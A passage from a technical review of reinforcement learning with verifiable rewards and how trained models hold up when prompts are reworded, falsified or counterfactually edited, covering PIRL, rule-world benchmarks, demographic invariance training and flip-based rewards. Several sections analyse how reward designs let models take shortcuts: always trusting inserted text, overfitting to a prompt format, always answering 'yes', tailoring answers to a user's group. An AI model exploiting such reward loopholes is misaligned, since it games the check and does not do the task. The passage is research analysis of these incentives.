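When a rationale begins with a false claim, robustness can conflict with agreement between the rationale and the answer. In one example, the inserted text placed some yellow apples at the top of the image. SpaceR continued the rationale on that basis, concluded that the apples were at the top, and then gave the right answer, "bottom right", by ignoring the rationale. Among the public models, those that best withstood misleading text also contradicted their rationales most often. To be both right and consistent, a model has to correct the false claim in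 its rationale before it answers.

Zhao and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer only if a judge found that it matched the rationale. This reward kept accuracy close to the rate of agreement between answers and rationales. But when they combined it with altered prompts, training became unstable and the model's outputs often collapsed. Training favoured the easy strategy of following correct captions and correct starts over learning to tell true text from false.

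A model that reads the images well would earn more reward by ignoring the added text than by always believing it. Half of the added texts in training were true, so always believing them would give the right answer on 50% of the altered prompts, while a model that ignored them and read the image correctly 75% of the time would be right on 75%. But always believing the text may be easier to learn. If the model rarely corrects a false start, most groups of eight responses to such a prompt will contain no response that is both right and consistent, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the starting model must already be able to tell valid text from invalid. They describe these runs as early attempts, so a different mixture of prompts or a gradual introduction of false starts might still work.

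### Overfitting to the prompt format

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, studied edits that reword the instruction without adding false information. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on exam questions, medical images and documents, using one instruction template in some runs and five in others. They tested every model with the standard template and with up to 15 others that had the same meaning. The table gives averages over their seven tests, calculated from the published scores, and PIRL is their own method.

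| Starting model | Training | Training template | Other templates | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO, one template | 52.2% | 49.2% | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO, five templates | 51.5% | 50.4% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | PIRL | 52.8% | 52.7% | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 55.4% | 55.8% | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GRPO, one template | 57.5% | 56.3% | 1.3 |
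| Qwen3-VL-8B | GRPO, five templates | 57.0% | 56.1% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | PIRL | 58.4% | 57.8% | 0.5 |

GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 2.3 points with one template, but when the template changed, the model scored 0.6 points below its starting point. Qwen3-VL-8B kept about half a point of its 2.1-point gain. The largest drop was on questions about pathology images, where the trained Qwen2.5 model fell from 48.1% to 41.4%, while the starting model fell only from 43.0% to 42.4%.

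This is some of the most direct evidence that RLVR can make a model less stable under harmless edits, because it includes the starting model and the edits add no false claims. But a template can also specify how to mark the final answer, so a trained model that solves the problem and then marks its answer in the old way could be scored as wrong. That would be a failure for software that has to find the answer automatically, but it would not mean that the model had misunderstood the question. The published accuracies don't separate these formatting errors from wrong answers.

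For GRPO with five templates, the score changes on all three medical tests are identical to a tenth of a point for the two starting models (−1.3, −2.6 and −1.3). The same is true of PIRL (+0.8, −0.8 and −2.7). Separate training runs on different models would rarely match so exactly, so these figures need independent replication.

Tang and colleagues explain the drop by arguing that training can give the same reward to models that behave differently on new prompts. Two models could both answer correctly in a box whenever the prompt asks for one, as every training prompt does, and so earn the same reward. If a new prompt asks for the answer in brackets, one model could use brackets while the other still uses a box. If 20% of test prompts ask for brackets, their scores would differ by 20 points. The argument proves only that the reward permits format overfitting, not that training will cause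 it. The training set for Yang and colleagues' agents had a similar ambiguity, because a line naming a web index appeared exactly when a search was needed.

### How prompt-invariant RLVR works

Prompt-invariant RLVR (PIRL) starts from five templates and adds a three-valued reward, a worst-case change to the instruction, and a penalty for inconsistent outputs.

The usual reward multiplies a format check by a correctness check, so a score of 0 could mean a wrong answer, a formatting mistake or both. If a model follows the format with probability f and is right with probability c, and the two are independent, the share of the reward's variance that reflects correctness within a given format outcome is

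(1 − c) ÷ (1 − fc)

With c = 0.5, this is 67% for a model that follows the format half the time and 91% for one that follows it 90% of the time. Confusing format with content therefore matters mainly for models that often break the format.

PIRL instead uses

reward = R + 0.01S

where R is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the requested format, and −1 if the scoring program finds no answer. S is a score between 0 and 1 from a separate model that judges whether one text follows from another. Suppose four responses include two correct answers, one properly formatted wrong answer and one with no readable answer. Under the usual reward, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Using only R, they are about +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51, so breaking the format now costs more than being wrong. Saying "I don't know" in the right format earns no more than a wrong guess, so the incentive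 to guess remains.

S can strongly affect the update despite its weight of 0.01, because PIRL standardizes R and S separately within each group, then combines them with another weight on S. If all the responses in a group have the same R, the update depends entirely on S, so even small differences in a text-matching score can have a large effect. The same could happen with the coherence scores in CE-PO.

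To find a worst-case instruction, PIRL makes a small change δ to the embeddings of the instruction's tokens:

new embedding = old embedding + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε is 10% of the median length of an instruction embedding. In each of four rounds, PIRL samples four responses, shifts δ to make low-reward responses more probable, and shortens δ if it exceeds ε. The model then trains on the resulting prompt. The image and the content of the question stay the same. The altered embeddings need not correspond to any real words, so resistance to them does not guarantee resistance to an actual rewording.

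The consistency penalty compares the model's next-token probabilities under the altered and original instructions:

penalty = average over tokens of KL(altered ‖ original)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the next token is "B" with probability 0.9 under the original instruction and 0.6 under the altered one, and "A" otherwise, its contribution is

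0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.31

PIRL holds the original distribution fixed while computing this update, so the penalty pulls the model's behaviour under the altered instruction towards its behaviour under the original. The penalty doesn't measure whether either answer is right, so PIRL still needs a reward for correctness. Searching for worst-case instructions adds about 25% to training time.

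### Which part of the remedy helped

PIRL had smaller average drops than GRPO and was more accurate with the original template. On GMAI-MMBench, a broad medical test, however, PIRL's 2.7-point drop was larger than the 1.3-point drop for GRPO with five templates.

An ablation on three exam tests with Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives little evidence that the more elaborate parts help. The row for using only five templates comes from the main results.

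| Training | Training template | Other templates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one template | 44.2% | 41.9% | −2.3 |
| Five templates only | 44.2% | 43.6% | −0.6 |
| Three-valued reward and worst-case instruction | 44.3% | 43.4% | −0.9 |
| Five templates and three-valued reward | 44.4% | 44.4% | 0.0 |
| Full PIRL | 44.5% | 45.1% | +0.6 |

Tang and colleagues treat differences below 1.5 points as inconclusive. They acknowledge that, by this standard, neither the three-valued reward nor the worst-case instruction has been shown to help beyond training on five templates. Using five templates with an accuracy-only reward removed 1.7 points of the 2.3-point drop, so most of the improvement seems to come from more varied prompts. For Qwen3-VL-8B over all seven tests, however, the extra templates reduced the drop only from 1.3 to 0.9 points.

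A harsher test also altered images, added distracting sentences and turned multiple-choice questions into open ones. These changes go well beyond rewording, and on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, every model lost 47 to 49 points, including the untrained ones. The results on radiology questions are more informative:

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
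| Starting model | 64.7% | 66.1% |
| GRPO, one template | 73.5% | 61.4% |
| GRPO, five templates | 71.0% | 61.9% |
| PIRL | 72.6% | 65.3% |

The GRPO model scored 8.8 points above the starting model on the original radiology questions but 4.7 points below it on the changed ones. The PIRL model did better than the GRPO model on the changed questions, but still scored slightly below the starting model. When each model had eight attempts at each original question, the starting model got at least one right answer on 77.0% of them and the GRPO model on 75.7%. GRPO had apparently made the model more reliable at producing answers it could already reach, but much of that reliability was lost when the questions changed.

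### What carries over to text-only models

The mechanism behind format overfitting does not depend on images. A text-only model can also earn full reward by learning one way to respond to one template, and GRPO would calculate advantages the same way. Varying the templates is an equally simple precaution when training text-only models.

The text-only evidence is less direct and mixed. Adding description to stories about beliefs lowered accuracy slightly more for Lu and colleagues' reinforcement-trained model than for its starting model, but changing the stories' settings hardly affected Zhong and colleagues' RLVR model. Both edits changed far more than the wording of an instruction. A better comparison would test text-only models on paraphrased prompts before and after RLVR and count formatting errors separately.

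The results on false captions are harder to apply to text-only models. In a text-only problem, the text is the only source of facts, so adding a false statement may change the right answer or make the problem contradictory. False starts have a closer text-only equivalent in the faulty partial solutions of *Fragile Thoughts*, which also lowered accuracy. The decline in agreement between rationale and answer could also occur in text-only models, because a reward for accuracy alone does not score the rationale in either case.

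Weak perception may make vision-language models unusually dependent on text. Tang and colleagues froze the image encoder during training, so reinforcement learning could change how the model used the encoded image but not the encoding itself. If the encoding omits a detail, the model may have only the prompt's wording to rely on. A text-only model can also misread its prompt, but it doesn't have to extract the facts from an image first.

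## Rewards that compare answers to the original and the edited prompt

The consistency penalty in PIRL moves a model's output under a reworded instruction closer to its output under the original, so it suits only edits that preserve the answer. When an edit changes the facts, the reward also has to reflect how the right answer changes.

### Worlds of rules that a program can solve

*NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026) generates small worlds of facts and rules and uses a program to work out the right answer in each. In one world, Alice is an apprentice on an emergency rescue. One rule forbids apprentices to enter an archive, another permits entry during an emergency rescue, and the emergency rule takes priority.

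| Edit | What changes | May Alice enter? |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Yes |
| Surface | The order of the facts and rules | Yes |
| Distractor | An irrelevant fact is new | Yes |
| Support | The emergency is gone | No |
| Priority | Neither rule takes priority | The conflict is unresolved |

The program applies the rules until nothing new follows, settles conflicts by priority, and records which rules prevailed and which were overridden. Running it on the original and edited versions shows exactly what the edit changed, so the answer key doesn't depend on a language model's judgment, unlike the one for the edited stories about beliefs.

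The collection has 270 original worlds with four edits each, which makes 1,080 pairs. Of these, 480 are for training and 240 for the main test, and no world appears in both.

For reinforcement learning, the model reads the original and edited versions in one prompt and fills in a record of their differences. The record includes the type of edit, whether the answer changed, both answers, and the changes in the supporting facts and in the conflicts between rules. The usual test of stability instead shows the model one version at a time. A model could describe the differences correctly when it sees both versions and still give its habitual answer when it sees only the edited one.

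### Three ways to reward the same record

Zhang compared three rewards, all used with GRPO. The exact-record reward gives most of its credit only if every field is right. The answer-only reward scores the field containing the two answers, gives some credit for format, and ignores everything else. Because this field covers both worlds, the answer-only reward is already closer to pair accuracy than the ordinary RLVR reward is.

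The relation reward also gives partial credit for describing how the two worlds are related. It groups surface and distractor edits into a family that preserves the answer, and support and priority edits into a family that changes it. Leaving out minor terms, its score for the named type of edit is

a × (exact type right) + b × (family right) − c × (family wrong)

Suppose, using invented weights, that a = 1 and b = c = 0.5, and that the true edit is to "support". Naming "support" scores 1.5, "priority" scores 0.5 and "surface" scores −0.5. The reward then adds credit for the other fields. The model earns this credit for leaving the lists of changes empty if the edit preserves the answer, and for filling them in if the edit changes it.

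In the first experiment, three copies of Qwen3-1.7B started from the same adapter, a small set of added weights that Zhang had trained for 60 steps with the exact-record reward. Each copy then trained for another 60 steps with a different reward.

| Qwen3-1.7B, 240 test pairs | Exact-record | Answer-only | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of edit right | 24.2% | 22.1% | 33.8% |
| Family right | 29.2% | 26.7% | 37.5% |
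| Family wrong | 57.5% | 62.5% | 43.3% |
| Answer field right | 5.0% | 5.0% | 3.8% |

The relation reward did best on the type and family of the edit, but its scores were poor. A model that wrote "priority" for every pair would get 25% of the types and 50% of the families right. After training with the relation reward, the model correctly named 48 of the 60 priority edits and 33 of the 60 support edits, 81 in total. It named none of the 120 answer-preserving edits correctly and can have placed at most nine of them in the right family.

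The two family scores add up to less than 100%, presumably because some responses contained no readable type. The remainder was 13% with the exact-record reward and 19% with the relation reward, so only about 20 of the 34 wrong-family errors that the relation reward removed became right answers.

With the relation reward, the model filled in the answer field correctly for 9 pairs, compared with 12 for each of the other rewards. At this size, the relation reward taught the model to recognize more of the edits that matter, but not to answer correctly.

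Zhang reports a highly significant gain in naming edits over the exact-record reward (p = 0.0006), but the test treats the four edits of one world as independent, and each reward had only one training run.

### What a larger model gained and lost

The second experiment started from a Qwen3-4B model that had been fine-tuned with supervision to write the records. Each reward was used in three training runs of 40 steps each.

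| Qwen3-4B, average of three runs | Exact-record | Answer-only | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of edit right | 60.8% | 54.0% | 59.4% |
| Family right | 79.0% | 70.3% | 78.1% |
| Answer field right | 61.0% | 74.3% | 74.7% |
| Support field right | 56.2% | 59.7% | 62.1% |
| All four change fields right | 43.1% | 43.5% | 44.3% |

Compared with the exact-record reward, the answer-only reward raised accuracy on the answer field by 13 points but lowered accuracy on the family by 9 points. The model began to write "support" far more often, even for edits that preserved the answer. The answer-only reward did not penalize this change because it does not score the type of edit.

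The relation reward kept all of the gain on the answer field and lost only about 1 point on the family. Training with it gave higher accuracy than the answer-only reward on both type and family in all three runs. But it added only 0.4 points on the answers, so it improved the model's description of the edit without making its answers much more stable.

The exact-record reward did worst on the answer field, probably because it often gave the model nothing to learn from. In 44% of its groups, all the responses earned the same reward, which makes every advantage zero. The share was 32% for the answer-only reward and 11% for the relation reward.

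These comparisons show how the rewards differ, but Zhang's main results omit the starting model's scores, so they don't show whether any of the rewards made the model worse. The benefits may also be narrow. On worlds with unfamiliar structures, such as chains of priorities, Qwen3-1.7B named 25.8% of edits whether it was trained with the relation reward or the exact-record reward.

### Why scoring each prompt separately can drive two answers apart

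In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the model sees the two versions of a prompt separately, as it would in ordinary use. The versions differ only in a person's race (black or white) or gender (female or male). This difference should not affect the response in 1,737 of the 2,582 pairs. For example, someone who asks how to save money in the long term should get equally good advice either way. The response should differ in another 379 pairs, such as when a user asks for notable female or male filmmakers.

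These requests have no single right answer, so the reward comes from a preference model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. GRPO standardizes the preference model's scores within each prompt's group of responses. This removes any overall preference for one version of the prompt, but it doesn't make the responses to the two versions alike.

Suppose the preference model gives these scores to a warm answer and a direct one:

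| | Warm answer | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt from a woman | 3 | 2 |
| Prompt from a man | 12 | 13 |

Standardization removes the extra ten points for the man's prompt. In a group with one answer of each style, the higher-scoring one gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1. Training therefore makes warm answers more likely for the woman and direct answers more likely for the man. GRPO never compares the two groups, so nothing in the update counteracts this difference.

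Demir and colleagues found both effects in the preference model they used. They took responses that mentioned neither race nor gender and scored each one under both versions of the prompt. Responses written for white users scored 0.331 higher under the white user's prompt. Responses written for black users also scored higher under the white user's prompt, but only by 0.153. The average of these two gaps, about 0.24, is a general preference for the white user's prompt, which cancels in GRPO. Half the difference between them, about 0.09, is a bonus that a response gets under the prompt it was written for. The corresponding bonus for gender was about 0.15. These bonuses lead GRPO to reinforce responses tailored to the user's group.

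### How to link the two answers

Demir and colleagues tried four ways of linking the prompts, and each left a typical fault in the responses:

| Method | What links the two prompts | Typical remaining fault |
|---|---|---|
| Response matching | A penalty if the next-token probabilities differ | Short demographic remarks, after which the responses drift apart |
| Reward symmetrization | The average of a response's scores under both prompts | Whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary |
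| Reward expectation matching | A penalty if the average scores differ | Advice that changes with the group |
| Transformed reward expectation matching | The same penalty, but with both sets of responses scored under the same prompt | Mostly unrequested comments and disclaimers |

Response matching resembles PIRL's penalty. It also penalizes harmless differences, such as "he" in one response and "she" in the other. Symmetrization avoids this but doesn't penalize unequal scores. A response that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it beats a response that scores 5 under both.

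Reward expectation matching adds this loss, where μ and μ′ are the average scores for the two prompts:

loss = ½(μ − μ′)²

To reduce the loss, the method adjusts the reward of each response. With r as the response's score, the adjustment is

−α(μ − μ′)(r − μ) for the first prompt, and +α(μ − μ′)(r − μ′) for the second

Suppose the averages are 6 and 4 and α is 0.1, the value used in the main experiments. A response to the first prompt that scores 7 loses 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2, while a response to the second prompt that scores 5 gains 0.2. The adjustment narrows the gap by making the worse-served user's responses better and the better-served user's responses worse, though the ordinary reward still pushes both averages up.

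However, the gap between 6 and 4 may exist only because the preference model scores everything higher under the first prompt. The transformed version removes this problem. It rewrites the responses to one prompt by swapping words such as "he" and "she", then scores them under the other prompt. If y and y′ are responses to the prompts x and x′, and τ is the swap, the loss is

½(average r(x, y) − average r(x, τ(y′)))² + ½(average r(x′, y′) − average r(x′, τ(y)))²

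Both averages inside each bracket use the same prompt, so any constant the preference model adds for that prompt cancels out. The swap follows fixed rules that leave quotations and phrases such as "White House" unchanged. It doesn't change names or subtler hints about a person's group.

### What invariance training achieved and what it cost

Demir and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Base after supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations that never referred to people. They trained it for 1,000 steps with ordinary GRPO and, separately, with each of the four methods. Every run used prompt pairs for which the response should stay the same.

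Ordinary GRPO produced responses that the preference model rated as more helpful but that treated groups less equally. It had the largest final gap on DiscrimEval, which measures how the probability of a yes/no decision, such as approving a loan, depends on the person's group. It also had the lowest accuracy on multiple-choice questions that call for equal treatment. Three language models rated the open-ended responses for consistent substance, equal assumptions about ability, neutral tone and absence of unrequested comments, and ordinary GRPO had the lowest ratings on all four.

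Transformed reward expectation matching had the highest ratings, but it only slowed the damage. The DiscrimEval gap grew under every method. At the start, the preference model scored responses written for a group almost the same as swapped responses written for the other group. After training with the transformed method, it scored the responses written for the group 0.41 to 0.97 higher.

The ratings are uncertain because each judge saw one response and had to imagine how it would read with the other group. Agreement between judges, corrected for chance, was only fair (0.26 on the pairs that should match). Response matching did well on multiple-choice tests but trailed on open-ended responses, so a stable choice between options does not guarantee a stable explanation.

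With α at 0.1, response quality scores on prompts that mention no one stayed close to those of ordinary GRPO. At 0.2, these scores and the judges' ratings fell. But the preference model that produced the scores also supplied the training reward, so the scores could miss faults that training had reinforced. One sample response from the response-matching run recommended Space Mountain twice in a list of Disneyland rides and gave precise approval ratings without a source.

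A model may also learn to ignore differences that matter. In another experiment, Demir and colleagues added pairs that call for different responses but applied the linking methods only to the pairs that should match. The judges rated the linked models' responses to the added pairs about as highly as the starting model's, whereas ordinary GRPO's ratings fell. Yet the transformed method was less accurate than ordinary GRPO on multiple-choice questions that call for different treatment. With this mixture of pairs, it also lost its advantage on DiscrimEval, where its gap ended as large as ordinary GRPO's.

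### What changes when a program checks the answer

Bias grew under ordinary GRPO at least partly because the preference model gave a bonus to tailored responses, so the growth is weak evidence about accuracy-only rewards. An automatic check gives no bonus for tailoring. If the right answer to both versions of a problem is 7, then "7" gets the same reward under both, and GRPO pushes both responses towards it.

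A right-or-wrong reward would also change what the expectation-matching loss measures. The averages μ and μ′ would be the accuracies on the original and edited prompts, so the loss would be half the square of the accuracy drop. With accuracies of 90% and 80%, it would be 0.005. A model could reduce the loss to zero by getting more of the originals wrong. If the accuracies were averaged over many pairs, the loss could also be zero when the model got only one prompt in every pair right, as long as the errors were split equally between originals and edits. Demir and colleagues avoid this last problem by computing the gap separately for each pair.

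### Noise in the reasoning steps

Group Causal Counterfactual Policy Optimization, the method in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, perturbs the reasoning and leaves the prompt alone. The model divides its rationale into marked steps. At the end of each step, the method takes the model's hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes its next output, and adds random noise. The step earns a high stability score if the noise barely changes the probabilities of the possible answers:

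stability = average of exp(−‖q − q′‖² ÷ τ)

Here q and q′ are the answer probabilities before and after the noise, and τ is a constant that sets how strict the stability score is. Suppose the noise changes the probabilities of two answers from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3. The squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, so with τ = 0.1 the stability score is about 0.45, compared with 1 when the probabilities don't change.

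The score does not depend on whether the answer is right. A model that always names the first hiding place in Ana's story may do so with such high confidence that small amounts of noise hardly affect its answer. The score also does not measure whether the answer would change if Ana stayed in the room. Like the sensitivity scores in CE-PO, it measures the effect of small internal changes, which may not resemble an edit to the facts.

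The method adds a second term to keep uninformative steps from scoring well. This term is the squared length of the hidden state after noise is added, divided by its squared length before. Because the size of the noise is a fixed fraction c of the state's length, the ratio averages about 1 + c² for every step. As described, the term is therefore hardly useful for distinguishing informative steps from empty ones, although the paper reports that each term helps.

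Both terms also have large weights. Each step's score is the outcome reward divided by the number of steps, plus 0.8 × (stability score + 0.9 × second term). In a ten-step rationale, a correct answer adds 0.1 to each step's score, the same amount as a 0.125 increase in that step's stability. A rationale with a wrong answer could therefore score higher than one with a correct answer if its steps are more stable.

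The method raised the average accuracy of three starting models on six mathematics tests by 3.1 to 4.6 points, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 points for GRPO. The paper lists GSM-Plus, a collection of edited GSM8K problems, among its tests, but the main results cover only the six unedited ones. They therefore show that the models became better at solving ordinary questions, but not whether their answers respond correctly to edits.

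### Why rewarding a changed answer fails

An apparently simpler reward gives credit whenever the model changes its answer. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, tried this in an early pilot and abandoned it. In their system, a proposer model suggests a hypothetical change to the evidence in a case. A solver model reads the suggestion and reconsiders the original case, whose right answer hasn't changed. The pilot rewarded the proposer whenever the solver changed its answer.

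The reward was the same for an edit that corrected the solver's prediction and an edit that made it wrong. In both cases, the proposer suggested raising the diastolic blood pressure of a hospital patient who had survived. For one patient, raising it from 52 to 70 lowered the solver's predicted probability of death from 0.637 to 0.148. For the other, raising it from 49 to 60 increased the probability from 0.029 to 0.593.

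For yes/no questions, the two quantities are

flip rate = share corrected + share harmed

gain in accuracy = share corrected − share harmed

When the two shares are equal, accuracy stays the same however often the answers change. Han and colleagues report that the two kinds of change cancelled out in their pilot, though they don't say how often each occurred.

A later experiment shows how badly the flip rate can rank two systems. The proposer learned from worked examples of when to revise an answer and when to keep it. The test had 138 multiple-choice questions in medical diagnosis, and the solver initially answered 48 of them correctly.

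| Examples used to train the proposer | Corrected | Harmed | Changed to another wrong answer | All changes | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 36 | 7 | 6 | 49 | 55.8% |
| 533 | 36 | 0 | 1 | 37 | 60.9% |

A reward for changed answers would give a higher score to the proposer trained on 400 examples because it caused 12 more changes, even though the other proposer was more accurate. Each row comes from a single run, but the reward would rank the proposers this way regardless of why they differed.

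Han and colleagues replaced the flip reward with one that depends first on correctness. If the solver's revised answer is wrong, bonuses such as the one for a plausible suggestion can't offset the penalty.

The pilot trained the proposer, not the solver, so it does not show what would happen to a model trained to change its own answers. The same flaw would still arise, because on answer-changing edits to yes/no questions, a reward for changing the answer would score two wrong answers the same as two right ones. A reward for repeating the answer on answer-preserving edits has the same flaw, and a model could earn it in full by always saying "yes".

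### Edits that cover only some of the causes

A reward based on both answers can still mislead a model if the edits are too narrow. For example, the statement "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from a description of a lady with two children who are eating pizza. Changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" makes the statement false. Joshi and He argue that a model trained only on edits to the verb may learn to ignore the number.

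To make the argument exact, they use a toy linear model that predicts a label of +1 or −1 from three features. The verb and the number are real causes of the label. The third feature is a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but is unrelated to it in the test data. In training, the verb, number and cue average 0.45, 0.89 and 1 when the label is +1, and the signs flip when it is −1. Each feature also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

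Editing the verb flips the verb feature and the label but leaves the number and the cue unchanged. In the combined data, each value of the number or the cue occurs equally often with both labels, so the model gives both features a weight of zero. That weight is correct for the cue but wrong for the number.

| Training data | Weight of verb | Weight of number | Weight of cue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
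| Originals only | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 76% |
| Originals and edits to the verb | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Originals and edits to both causes | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0 | 84% |

Editing only the verb leaves the model 9 points worse than with no edits, because it stops using the strongest real cause along with the cue. Editing both causes solves the problem. If a feature's strength is the square of its average, the verb has 20% of the real causes' combined strength in this example. Joshi and He state that incomplete edits do harm when this share is below about 77%. Working through their equations gives a threshold of 50% instead, but 20% is below both.

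Results with real text are mixed. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on 700 sentence pairs and 700 edited versions, using one type of edit at a time, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on the same number of unedited pairs. Training on edits that insert words raised accuracy on that type of edit from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it from 75.2% to 67.8% on edits that replace words and from 69.3% to 55.0% on edits that add or remove a negation.

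On yes/no questions about a passage, training on word replacements helped with all five types of edit tested. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples belonged to the edited set, so the model could still learn from the others about causes that the edits missed. On a separate collection of sentence pairs, accuracy rose with the number of edit types when the training set stayed the same size.

People who write edits can also introduce new shortcuts. Joshi and He found that the edited sentence pairs strengthened two existing shortcuts, which let a model predict the label from a negation or from a large overlap in words between the two sentences.

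These experiments used supervised learning, but the argument also applies to rewards. If every training edit changes whether Ana stays in the room, neither a reward for accuracy nor one that compares the two answers will teach a model what to do when Ben moves the keys to a different place.

### Whether accuracy on both versions would be enough

A model that answers every original and every edited prompt correctly is also perfectly stable, so rewarding accuracy on each prompt separately has the same ideal solution as rewarding the model only when it answers both prompts in a pair correctly. Imperfect models can still rank differently under the two rewards.

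Suppose a model that reasons through Ana's stories gets only 40% of the originals and 40% of the edits right, independently of each other. The shortcut of always naming the first place gets every original right and every edit wrong.

| Strategy | Average accuracy on the two versions | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 50% | 0% |
| Reasoning | 40% | 16% |

When the model reasons correctly less than half the time, a reward for plain accuracy favours the shortcut, while a reward for answering both the original and the edited prompt correctly favours reasoning. Above that threshold, both rewards favour reasoning. Comparing the two answers should therefore help most early in training or on hard problems.

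To use such a reward, GRPO would have to treat a response to the original and a response to the edit as a single joint response, and compare it with other joint responses to the same pair of prompts. Multiplying the rewards for the original by the model's accuracy on the edit would not work, because it would scale every reward in the group by the same number, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel that number.

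The experiments offer only indirect evidence on whether comparing the answers justifies the added complexity. Zhang used supervised fine-tuning to train a model only on the correct answers to original and edited worlds, shown separately, and it answered both kinds perfectly. It never gave a fully correct explanation of why a wrong answer was wrong, but its training had included no such explanations. In the reinforcement learning runs with Qwen3-4B, the model got both answers right in 74.3% of cases with a reward for only the two answers, and in 74.7% with the relation reward. The simpler reward did practically as well on the answers, although the model saw both versions together in these runs.

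Demir and colleagues' ordinary GRPO run trained on the original and edited versions as separate prompts with the same reward, and this simple approach failed. However, that reward combined the preference model's score with a bonus for tailored responses. In the earlier results on reworded instructions, by contrast, training on varied templates with an accuracy-only reward removed most of the drop for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

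None of these experiments trains two models on the same original and edited prompts, one with plain accuracy rewards on each prompt presented separately and the other with an added reward for getting both prompts in a pair right, and then compares their pair accuracy on new kinds of edit.
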